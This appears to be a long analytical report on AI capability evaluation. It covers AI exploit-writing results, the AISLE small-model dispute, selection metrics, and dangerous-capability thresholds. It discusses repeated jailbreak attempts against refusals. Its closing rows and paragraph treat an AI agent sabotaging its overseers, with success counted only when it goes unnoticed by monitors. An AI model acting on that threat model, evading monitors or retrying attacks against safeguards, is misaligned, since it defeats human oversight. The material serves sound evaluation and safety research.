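Selection also affected a test on publicly known flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux flaws, and it picked 40 as promising. It then wrote working attacks for more than half of the 40, two of which the researchers described in detail. The success rate was therefore over 50% on the flaws the model chose and over 20% on the full list, but readers couldn't work out either rate from the two write-ups alone.

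### Changing only the model

Evaluators can measure the generator's contribution by keeping the procedure fixed and changing the model. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Their post doesn't give the number of attempts for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic includes it in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks. The model made five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, or 250 in all, so 181 successes is a rate of 72.4%. This matches the system card's chart, as transcribed by hugobowne in *Firefox 147*. The chart puts Opus 4.6 at 0.8%, or two successes in 250. According to a footnote in the post, the target was an imitation of part of the browser, without some of its main defences.

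Both models started from the same crashes, and an attempt counted as a success only if the attack copied a secret file, which a program can check. The difference in results therefore comes from the model. If each attempt by Opus 4.6 had an independent 0.8% chance of success, it would need about 160 attempts to match one attempt by Mythos Preview. This estimate is based on only two successes, so the true number could be between roughly 45 and 1,300.

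Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, which Mythos Preview picked out repeatedly from different starting points. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still did better than its predecessors. Across the versions with and without those two flaws, it exploited four flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

The test also involved no searching, because Opus 4.6 had already found all the crashes, so it measures the ability to exploit a flaw. In another Anthropic test, which does include some searching, the company ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash the model could cause. The table also includes two outside benchmarks of known flaws from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

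| Test | Size | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, working attack | 250 attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs, milder crashes | About 7,000 runs | 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source programs, full control | About 7,000 runs | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench, highest level | 41 flaws, six attempts each | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, using the intended flaw | 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |

With one run each, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many of the milder crashes as Opus 4.6. Its lead in turning a flaw into a full attack was far larger.

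The ExploitBench row measures coverage, since one success in six attempts was enough. On ExploitGym, counting attacks through other flaws too raises the scores to 36 and 226 and shrinks the newer model's lead from about ten times to six. Anthropic still uses the Firefox test and reports that Mythos 5.1 did much better on it than Claude Opus 5.

Flaw counts from ordinary use can't separate the model's contribution from the procedure's in this way. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 using Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and much better techniques for using them. Between the two releases, Mozilla had built its own system for running many agents in parallel, testing their claims and removing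 duplicates. Its engineers found that better models improved every stage of this system, but they don't report running both models over the same files, so the increase is evidence for the combined effect of the models and the techniques.

### AISLE's small models

The strongest challenge to Anthropic's account came from AISLE, a competing startup that also uses AI to find software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder, Stanislav Fort, argues that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model. Fort gave small, cheap models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, detected a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully and another came close, but the rest did not, including one that classified the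 code as sound.

Critics objected to how much help the models had received. The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists this help as the code to look at, a description of the flaw and hints about its type. A commenter in another discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, compared finding a needle in a haystack with finding a "needle with two pieces of straw". Fort had conceded much of this in his caveats, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search.

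A more damaging criticism came from a reader, Chase Brower, who gave one of the small models the corrected version of the FreeBSD code and found that it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the corrected code in 12 of 18.

A warning from these models multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 1.5, according to the odds formula for verifiers. If one function in a thousand had a flaw, they would report it along with about 670 sound ones. The false alarm rate on ordinary code may be lower, because a corrected function looks almost exactly like the flawed one. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) mixed flawed and sound functions and found that leading models flagged 15% to 46% of the sound ones. The paper promotes its own specialised model, which flagged 9.7%.

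### When someone else picks the file

Whoever chose the code for AISLE's first test had already done part of the search. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files, so naming the right one gives as much information as answering about 15 yes-or-no questions, in the sense of Gowers's hints for proofs. A cheap scanner can read every file instead of relying on the hint, but each extra file is another chance of a false alarm. At one false alarm per hundred files, scanning the whole kernel would produce about 350.

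In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple scanner that passes each file to a small model, asks it for flaws, and has it recheck its findings several times. He first tested it on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, before and after the correction. Three of the models had also been used in the earlier test, where they flagged the flawed function in nine of nine runs and the corrected one in four of nine. With the scanner, those three detected the flaw in six of nine runs and reported it in the corrected file in one of nine. The rechecking therefore seems to have removed false alarms but also some correct detections, though the samples are very small and the counts exclude false alarms about anything else in the file.

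Fort then scanned the whole kernel. All his experiments that weekend, including this one, cost under $100. Hundreds of findings passed the rechecking, and he reviewed the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Several were real and previously unreported, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. This is good evidence that small models can find new flaws without a hint.

It doesn't show that the scanner would have led anyone to Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw. Fort argues that a larger search wouldn't change what the model detects, because the model is given one file at a time. He is right about generation, but the scanner's report of that flaw would also have had to rank among the 30 or 40 he reviewed, out of hundreds.

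In an outside test, *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 files around the known flaw, using two open models. Both runs missed the flaw, and one reported 30 others, of which one was real. The misses were partly bad luck, since on reruns with the right file the first model detected the flaw 17 times out of 17, and the second model's recheck accepted it 11 times out of 14. To filter out false alarms, clearbluejar, who teaches a course on such methods, added a step that checked whether an attacker could reach the code. This cut the 30 reports to five. The step also kept the known flaw in all five trials, though clearbluejar had to supply that report separately because it wasn't among the 30.

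The other flaws Anthropic showcased are harder to find, even when a model is given the right file. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six of these flaws. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with no hints about it. Six of the 54 attempts succeeded, including four on the FreeBSD flaw, while all nine attempts at the OpenBSD flaw failed.

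That is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. They could read the code but not attack a running program, and each attempt was limited to 15 minutes per stage. A model that finds a flaw in a quarter of its attempts would still miss it three times in a row 42% of the time. The paper also lists one model as Claude Opus 4.7 but gives the identifier of Claude Opus 4, which is from May 2025.

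AISLE's later benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (2026), contains 95 flaws that the company's AI system had found. The best small model, given the right files, found 65 of them. The choice of tasks favours AI, because it excludes any flaw that AISLE's system had missed.

A fairer test would give every model whole codebases, most of them free of flaws, and count false alarms as well as flaws found. *Antaeus* (2026) comes closest, since it searches whole repositories for logic errors and varies the model and the procedure separately. Its procedure found 20 of 35 flaws with Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4, while the best competing procedure found 13. Changing the model therefore reduced the number of flaws found by six, and changing the procedure would have reduced it by at least seven. The *Antaeus* procedure also raised more false alarms than the competing agents.

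*Code-Augur* (2026) gives Fort's argument more support. With DeepSeek, an open model, its procedure found more flaws on average than two other systems did with Claude. These tests show that a good procedure can make up for a weaker model, but none of them includes Mythos Preview, so they don't measure how far behind it the weaker models are.

### A clear jump in attacks, a less clear one in discovery

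In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test the ability to exploit flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI considered this a major advance.

Its conclusion about discovery was less certain. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

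Epoch AI also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. That inference seems fair, but the result is a poor comparison of the models because the earlier tools searched curl first, leaving little for any later model to find, however good it is.

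Epoch AI guesses that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. If so, much of the improvement is in selection. That improvement may come from the model's skill at attacks, since a working attack confirms a suspected flaw.

*SoK*, a survey from November by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), supports the view that discovery was already well advanced. They find that AI agents could discover, confirm and fix real flaws without human help by October 2025, and that openly available models could discover and confirm them within months. They judge a system by the share of its reports that are correct, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed in real software. A system that reports one easy flaw and stops would score 100% on that measure.

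## Test designs that measure generation and selection separately

Mozilla fixed far more Firefox flaws once it had a better model, but it had also improved its techniques, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. An evaluator who plans for this question can answer it, mostly with runs that an ordinary evaluation already includes.

### Four numbers from one set of runs

The evaluator first fixes the generator and writes down what counts as one attempt, including the model version, prompt, tools, temperature, and limits on time and length. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics. At the highest effort setting, 16% of its answers reached the 81,920-token cap, compared with none at the lowest, so a higher cap might have improved the high-effort score.

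The evaluator then runs the same number of attempts at every task and keeps them all, including crashes and timeouts. *TeamBench* (2026) tested teams of AI agents, with one agent acting as verifier. Of 2,025 runs that mixed models from three providers, 942 produced no valid verdict. In the rest, the verifiers accepted between 36% and 77% of incomplete work, depending on the provider. These rates fall if a missing verdict counts as a failure, but the verifiers still look poor.

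The evaluator can use these records to calculate the single-attempt success rate, coverage at several values of k, returned-answer accuracy, and selection accuracy. Selection accuracy is how often the selector returns a correct candidate when there is at least one.

Returned-answer accuracy equals coverage times selection accuracy, but Emadi warns that this generally doesn't hold when coverage and selection accuracy are each averaged across tasks. Suppose one task has coverage of 100% and selection accuracy of 90%, and another has 20% and 10%. The system returns a correct answer 90% of the time on the first and 2% on the second, for an average of 46%. Multiplying the average coverage (60%) by the average selection accuracy (50%) gives only 30%. An evaluator can avoid this error by pooling every case that has a correct candidate, across all tasks, and counting how many the selector got right.

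Hariri and colleagues add a measure of consistency. For each number t from 1 to k, they report the share of tasks on which at least t of k attempts are correct. At t = 1 this is coverage, and at t = k it is the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds. The average of these shares over all t is the single-attempt rate.

gpt-oss-20b made 80 attempts at each of 3,600 graduate-level questions. At high effort, it answered 45% of questions correctly on a single attempt, on average, and 82% correctly at least once (its coverage). It never solved 650 of the questions and always solved 341, so a selector could affect the result only on the other 2,609. The questions are multiple-choice, so some of the coverage probably comes from guessing.

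### Several selectors on one pool

An evaluator can compare selectors by giving them all the same stored answers, so that any difference in score comes from selection and not from chance variation in the answers. Hariri and colleagues did this with 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which had the highest single-attempt success rate of the 20 configurations they tried.

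| Selector | Correct answers returned |
|---|---|
| One answer at random | 75.6% |
| Most common answer | 78.3% |
| Highest total probability | 77.5% |
| Highest average probability per token | 65.8% |
| Verifier that sees the official answer | 89.2% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 91.7% |

Choosing by average probability per token, the rule used to pick Codex's programs in 2021, did almost ten points worse than choosing at random. Anyone who saw only the score under that rule would have underrated the model. The second and third rows differ by a single problem, so they don't show which rule is better.

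Comparing selectors on a shared pool is still unfair if one of them helped choose the tasks. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), four of the five selectors chose from the same pool. But two models had to approve each altered problem before it entered the test, and one of them later served as the independent checker. The checker had therefore already answered every altered problem in the test correctly.

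The result can also depend on task difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers for a fixed generator. GPT-4o was clearly better on hard problems but barely better on the hardest ones.

*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes selection from repair, in which a system sends an answer back for changes and may get a new one that was never in the pool. A fixed pool of answers therefore can't show the benefit of repair. It also can't show how much a system saves by stopping early, because all the answers already exist. To measure either effect, the evaluator has to run each whole system from the start.

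### Several generators through one selector

Hariri and colleagues also passed answers from four generators to one verifier, which scored each answer without seeing the official answer. The verifier, Qwen3.6-35B, was also one of the generators. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Generator | Coverage with 80 attempts | Returned-answer accuracy | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
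| Qwen3.6-35B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 80% |

Going from medium to high effort raised coverage by less than two points but returned-answer accuracy by six, so better coverage does not explain the whole accuracy gain. The verifier did not change, but its selection accuracy rose, probably because more of the candidates were correct.

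A weak verifier can also have high selection accuracy. Given one correct and one wrong answer picked at random from Qwen3.6's output, the verifier scores the correct one higher about 74% of the time, compared with 88% for gpt-oss. So the verifier was worse at judging its own model's answers, even though selection accuracy was highest on them. The evaluator should therefore also measure how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers from each generator, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends.

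### Swapping both parts

A two-by-two experiment makes both comparisons. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen programming model both to fix software and to write tests that expose bad fixes. They then used the untrained and trained versions in each role on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues kept out of training.

| | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
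|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 31.9% | 36.5% |
| Trained generator | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The trained verifier adds 4.6 points with the untrained generator and 4.5 with the trained one. The trained generator adds 6.6 or 6.5 points, depending on the verifier. About 60% of the total gain of 11.1 points therefore comes from generation.

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the two contributions add rather than multiply, but their results are consistent with both. They estimate an interaction of −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 2.4. If the contributions multiplied, the last cell would be 44.1%, an interaction of about +1 point, which is well inside that interval. Emadi points out more generally that whether two resources seem to reinforce each other can depend on the scale of the score.

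It's also unclear how many candidates the verifier chose from. The 31.9% and 43.0% figures match the two models' first-attempt success rates. A filter with one candidate can't raise a score, so the trained verifier must have had several candidates or caused the agent to revise its work. With eight candidates, the two matched pairs scored 33.5% and 50.5%. Anyone copying the design should state the number of candidates in every cell.

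### Random selectors and weak generators

A random selector shows what a system would score with no selection skill. Its expected score is the single-attempt rate, so it requires no extra computation. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* uses the first candidate as its baseline, which has the same expected score if the attempts are independent. For a verifier that can reject every candidate, a fairer control would accept candidates at random at the same rate as the verifier.

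The opposite control uses a weak generator. The evaluator replaces the model with a much worse one, or with random changes to a starting answer, and keeps the search and the selector the same. If the system still scores nearly as well, the original model contributed little to the score. AISLE did something similar with small models but didn't repeat Anthropic's search.

*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) comes closer to measuring generation and selection separately. It tested verifiers of increasing strength on research ideas from language models in two domains. The stronger verifiers caught more of the bad candidates the experimenters had planted, but the discoveries did not improve. A later analysis found that adding random proposals would have improved the results in one domain, so the model's proposals there lacked useful candidates that random ones could supply.

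Pairing the selector with a weak generator can overstate the selector's contribution. Tests catch a weak model's mistakes more easily than a strong model's, so the selector performs better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators should also test the weak generator at several budgets, including one equal to the cost of the original run, because it may need more attempts.

Evaluators can test the selector separately, using candidates they know to be right or wrong. *Veritas* (2026) requires the official verifier to accept the reference solution and to give the same verdicts in three runs. The candidate set must include some that the verifier accepts and some that it rejects, which exposes a verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything.

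Planted mistakes may be too easy to detect, though. Mohsin and colleagues' trained verifier rejected 91% of wrong fixes made with familiar kinds of alteration, but only 74% of those that other AI systems wrote in real attempts.

| Comparison | What it identifies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Several selectors, one pool | Differences in selection alone | Hariri and colleagues |
| Several generators, one selector | Which generator works best with that selector | Calculated from Hariri and colleagues' results |
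| Two generators crossed with two verifiers | What each part adds, and whether they interact | Mohsin and colleagues |
| Random choice of candidate | What selection adds to a typical attempt | *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, using the first candidate |
| Random verifier with the same acceptance rate | Whether the verdicts carry any information | A proposal, reasoned from the formula for verifiers |
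| Weak generator | How much the search and selector achieve without a good model | A proposal, reasoned from the AISLE dispute |

### When every attempt fails

If n attempts all fail, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on the success rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

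The rule of thumb uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Mohsin and colleagues use the exact formula for tests that caught all 32 deliberately broken programs. It gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 8.9% on the share of such programs that would get past the tests, while the rule of thumb gives 9.4%.

After a hundred failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be 3%. At that rate, the next hundred attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time. An evaluator would need to see about 5,800 failures and no successes to be confident that someone else's hundred attempts have less than a 5% chance of including a success.

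When the attempts cover many tasks, the limit applies only to the average success rate across those tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts on 56 open conjectures limit its average success rate there to 1.7%. For a single conjecture that it tried three times, the limit is 63%. The calculation also assumes that the verifier marks answers correctly. If it misses half of the correct answers, the limit doubles.

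### Forecasting success at larger scales

A few successes on the easier tasks allow a forecast. Kazdan and colleagues assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They find the values that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely. The forecast is then

coverage at k attempts = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

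where B is the beta function. For large k, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−α), which is the power law from earlier.

Coverage at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, so Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. They break ties by choosing the task with the fewest attempts.

They tested the method on sets of mathematics and programming problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each. Using only 10,000 attempts in total, they forecast coverage at up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of older methods, with less than a tenth of the squared error for some models. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes often predicted coverage above 100%.

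The method can overestimate coverage when some tasks are impossible for the model, because a beta distribution implies that coverage eventually reaches 100%, however bad the model is. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a test in which the model solved each task in one half with 30% probability per attempt and never solved the rest, so coverage could not exceed 50%. With equal attempts per task, the forecast was too high, because a few failures are not enough to distinguish a hard task from an impossible one. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks reduced this error quickly.

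Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study another kind of repetition, in which people word their requests differently. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces a particular output, then rank the prompts by the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the top ten prompts and extend it to higher scores.

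Under this rule, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the best prompt by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has gone from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 1.8, so the best of 100,000 prompts should work about 1.7% of the time.

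Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how the best of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would perform. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 250. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

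These forecasts are for one exact output, whose probability can be read directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, which sampled whole answers and counted the ones with the right content, the average forecast error was a factor of about 1.5.

The forecast depends heavily on ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can shift it a lot. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues checked it over no more than three powers of ten. For an agent that works for hours, the evaluator would have to estimate each prompt's probability from repeated runs, which would often be too expensive.

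### Counting the cost

METR discusses a measure that Erol and colleagues call cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the model's success rate. If a model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, a correct answer costs $5 on average. For a model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, the average is $4.

This assumes that recognising a correct answer is free. If a person has to check each answer at a cost of $1, the cheap model costs $55 per correct answer and the expensive one $6. An evaluator who left out the cost of checking would think the two models cost about the same per correct answer.

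Emadi gives an example in which better selection helps more than extra attempts. A system has a budget of 12 units, generating each candidate uses 1 unit, and 20% of candidates are correct. A selector that uses 0.1 units per candidate leaves room for ten candidates, and one that uses 0.8 leaves room for six. If the first selector has a selection accuracy of 65% and the second 95%, the system returns a correct answer 58% of the time with the first and 70% with the second.

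Cost per correct answer works best for a single task. Across several tasks, the average cost is infinite if the model can't solve one of them at all. Total spending divided by the number of tasks solved is finite if the model solves at least one, but it isn't an estimate of what the next task would cost.

Testing at a single budget can also mislead when scores are still rising. In its note, METR therefore treats a score as a function of spending and considers one point enough only if the curve is nearly flat. RE-Bench, an older test of AI research engineering, compared people and agents over a range of time budgets. An agent could split its time into several shorter runs, and its best run counted. METR cites RE-Bench to support the view that agents' scores usually level off sooner than people's.

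METR (July 2026) turned this comparison into a single number, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as people with the same budget. METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If an agent's improvement levelled off at 4%, its horizon would be about $10,000, the budget at which people would catch up.

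The horizon is unstable when the two curves are nearly parallel. If an agent starts 0.1 points ahead and then pays $2,600 for each 1%, people catch up at $6,500. A lead of 0.2 points doubles the horizon to $13,000, and if the agent is always ahead, there is no horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes METR's caveat that the study covers only AI working alone, while researchers mostly use AI as a tool.

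None of these measures separates generation from selection, because the money can be spent on either. An evaluator could plot the curve once for a single long run and once for the best of several runs, and report both horizons.

### What elicitation reveals and what it adds

Evaluators can raise a model's score with better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples) or best-of-n sampling. Whether a method reveals ability the model already had or adds new ability depends mostly on the information it supplies.

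Prompts usually reveal ability that a model already has. Hou's small base model answered hardly any school mathematics questions until the prompt included three worked examples, which are too few to teach the subject. But when a prompt sets out the steps for solving a particular task, whoever wrote it has done part of the work. Evaluators can check for this by finalizing the prompt before testing it on new tasks.

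Tools add to what the system can do, though the model still has to use them well. A debugger gives an agent facts about a running program that the agent couldn't reliably work out by reading the code. If everyone who uses the model also has a debugger, it makes sense to count the debugger as part of the generator.

Fine-tuning can add new ability or make existing ability easier to use. As a control, Mohsin and colleagues trained one copy of their model only to format its replies and call its tools properly, without showing it any solutions. That copy fixed 32.6% of the 270 issues, compared with 31.9% before training and 35.2% after training on full examples. So only about a fifth of the improvement came from making existing ability easier to use, though this estimate is rough because the gains were just two and nine issues. Another possible control is to fine-tune a much weaker model on the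 same examples. If it catches up with the stronger model, the examples probably supplied the ability.

Best-of-n sampling shows what a model can generate, since every candidate comes from the model, but the selector adds information about which candidate to keep. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, measures generation without selection. If the model itself chooses among the candidates, a user can get the same benefit by paying for the extra attempts.

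Failing to elicit a capability proves little, because it shows only that the methods tried didn't work on those attempts. Meta published a security benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, without trying to get the best performance out of the models. Google's Project Naptime then used basic elicitation techniques to raise the score on one class of the benchmark's tests from 5% to 100%.

Jones and colleagues point out that optimising a prompt, or fine-tuning a model to draw out a behaviour, can still miss the behaviour if it searches in the wrong place or stops too soon. Optimisation can also find a behaviour that is too rare to matter in practice, so when it succeeds, evaluators need to estimate how often the behaviour would occur without the optimised prompt.

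A positive control can make a failure more informative. Evaluators can run the same scaffold on a public benchmark where the model's best score is known, or on easier versions of the task that the model should solve. If the model fails those too, the setup is probably at fault. Evaluators should also read some of the failed runs, because a missing file or a broken tool can look like a lack of ability.

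### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to separate generation from selection. "Both" means Emadi and Hariri et al. each ask for the item in some form.

| Item to report | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| How the evaluator chose the tasks, and which ones they removed | Emadi, in part |
| What counts as one attempt, with the model version, prompt, tools, sampling settings and limits | Both |
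| Every attempt, including failed and discarded ones | Hariri and colleagues, for exact replay |
| Single-attempt rate, coverage at several k, selection accuracy and returned-answer accuracy | Both |
| The selector's information, thresholds, rule for ties, and output when it accepts nothing | Both |
| How often the selector accepts correct and wrong answers from this generator | *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* |
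| Scores with a random selector and a weak generator | A proposal, from the controls above |
| Which elicitation methods the evaluator tried, and on which tasks | Emadi, as part of development cost |
| Total cost, including selection, human time and failures | Both, except that neither itemises human time |
| Uncertainty, with an upper limit when nothing succeeded | Both, except for the limit |

Emadi's version is a form he calls a resource envelope. Evaluators mark any missing resource figure as unknown or deliberately excluded and say how it affects the comparison. He filled it in for a 2025 study by Snell and colleagues, who reported that a better way of allocating computation achieved the same accuracy with up to four times less of it. Their computation total left out the 2,048 answers they had generated per question to estimate its difficulty, while the searches themselves used at most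 256.

Hariri and colleagues focus on reproducibility and distinguish two ways to repeat a result. An exact replay reproduces the same answers and decisions, which requires the same software versions, number formats and batch schedule, plus a record of the random draws. In a statistical rerun, evaluators make fresh attempts and check whether the new score is compatible with the old one. Evaluators often calculate uncertainty by resampling the tasks, which ignores the variation that fresh attempts would bring.

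Outsiders usually can't replay a commercial model exactly because they don't control the servers. The best alternative is to use stored attempts, and Hariri and colleagues have released 1.4 million of them. Anyone can test a new selector on these attempts without paying to generate them again, but they would still have to run the models to find out whether a new batch would be as good.

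## What should count towards a dangerous-capability threshold

A developer who has measured a model's single-attempt success rate, its coverage and the cost of an attempt still has to decide which figure to compare with a threshold. Suppose the model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Someone who gets only one attempt has a 1% chance of success, but someone who can make 100 independent attempts for free, and can tell which one worked, has a 63% chance of at least one success.

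One view is that only the first figure matters. Thresholds exist to prevent harm, and a misuser will combine the model with any tools, retries and filters available. Anthropic's researchers found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs, and an attacker who had paid for that search wouldn't care how many runs had failed. On this view, evaluators should test the whole system a misuser could build, and report its coverage.

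The argument works if the misuser has a verifier, has the resources for the attempts and can keep trying after a failure. For several of the harms that worry developers, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

### When the misuser can't check, pay or fail safely

Without a verifier, the misuser can't tell which of the 100 candidates work, so the chance of picking a working one is back to 1%. A poor check that accepts every working candidate and 5% of the others raises that chance to only about 17%, and more attempts would hardly raise it further.

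Money and time limit the number of attempts. A misuser who can pay for only ten has a 10% chance of at least one success, and checking each candidate uses part of the same budget.

A failed attempt may also end the whole effort, for example because the target raises an alarm. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failure ends the effort. To succeed on attempt i, the misuser must first fail i − 1 times and be able to carry on each time. Each such failure has probability r = (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding up the chances over N attempts gives

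chance of success = p × (1 − r^N) / (1 − r)

The table uses p = 1% and N = 100.

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

The two figures in the opening example are the top and bottom rows. When p and q are both small and there is no limit on attempts, the chance of success is close to p/(p + q), so it depends on the ratio of p to q. At q = 10%, going beyond 100 attempts would add practically nothing, but a better model that raised p from 1% to 10% would raise the chance of success from 9% to 53%.

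A developer's own monitoring increases q, because the developer can close an account after a few suspicious requests. Counting this increase in a capability test would be circular, since the test is meant to decide whether the model needs such safeguards. The protection would also disappear if someone stole the model's weights and ran it privately. Evaluators should therefore include only the risks of failure that someone misusing the model would face without those safeguards, such as detection by an administrator at the target.

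OpenAI already allows for repeated attempts when it tests whether users can trick a model into giving harmful help. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model given a budget of n attacks passes only if it withstands all of them. Repeated attempts can be much more likely to succeed than a single one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a 91.5% refusal rate for a different set of such attacks, all about cybersecurity. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at that rate, at least one would get through 59% of the time.

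### Matching the figure to the actor

The table matches a figure to each kind of actor. These matches are a proposal based on the arithmetic above, and no developer has adopted them as policy.

| Actor | How they check a result | Cost of a failure | Figure that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writing an exploit on their own computer | Run it | A little computing | Coverage at a budget they can afford |
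| Intruder in a monitored network | Usually see whether it worked | Possibly the whole operation | Chance of success before detection |
| Novice seeking help with biology | Slow laboratory work | Weeks of effort | Returned-answer accuracy |
| Expert team in biology | Judgement, then laboratory work | Weeks of effort, which they can better afford | Returned-answer accuracy with experts choosing |
| Group running a propaganda campaign | Noisy signs such as replies | Very little | Average effect per person, times the number of people |
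| AI agent acting against its overseers | The agent's own judgement | Perhaps every later chance | Single-attempt rate, counting only unnoticed successes |
| Company automating its research | Tests and researchers' time | Computing and staff time | Cost per accepted result |

Cybersecurity appears twice because an attack can have a private stage and a public one. An attacker can often test software on their own copy of the target, where a failure sets them back little and nobody notices it. Once the attacker is inside someone else's network, a failure may alert the defenders, so a high score on the private stage doesn't guarantee success on the public one.

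Results that the security company Irregular gave OpenAI show why the distinction matters. On ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra solved nine at least once, compared with six for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average success rate was 59%, up from 27%. The newer model would let someone who can retry freely solve 50% more scenarios, but it would more than double the expected number of successes for someone with one attempt at each.

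In biology, a long list of candidate answers may be of little use to a novice, who can't tell which are right without slow laboratory work. Experts can discard bad answers sooner, so the same model may be more dangerous when they use it, even if its coverage is the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has separate thresholds for people with basic technical backgrounds and for well-resourced teams, such as a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. An evaluator could follow the same division by having novices choose among a model's answers in one test and experts in another.

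In persuasion, the average effect across many people matters more than finding one good candidate. A campaign that changes the minds of 1% of a million people has persuaded 10,000, and it doesn't need to know which ones. A campaign can also drop messages that seem to be failing, but replies and shares are a weak guide to which ones to drop, because people may share an argument without believing it.

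An agent that tries to sabotage its overseers may get only one chance, since people who catch it will probably shut it down. Anthropic accordingly says that developers must rule out irreversible sabotage, which "would generally mean unnoticed". A test would overstate this danger if it counted an attempt as successful even though a monitor caught it.

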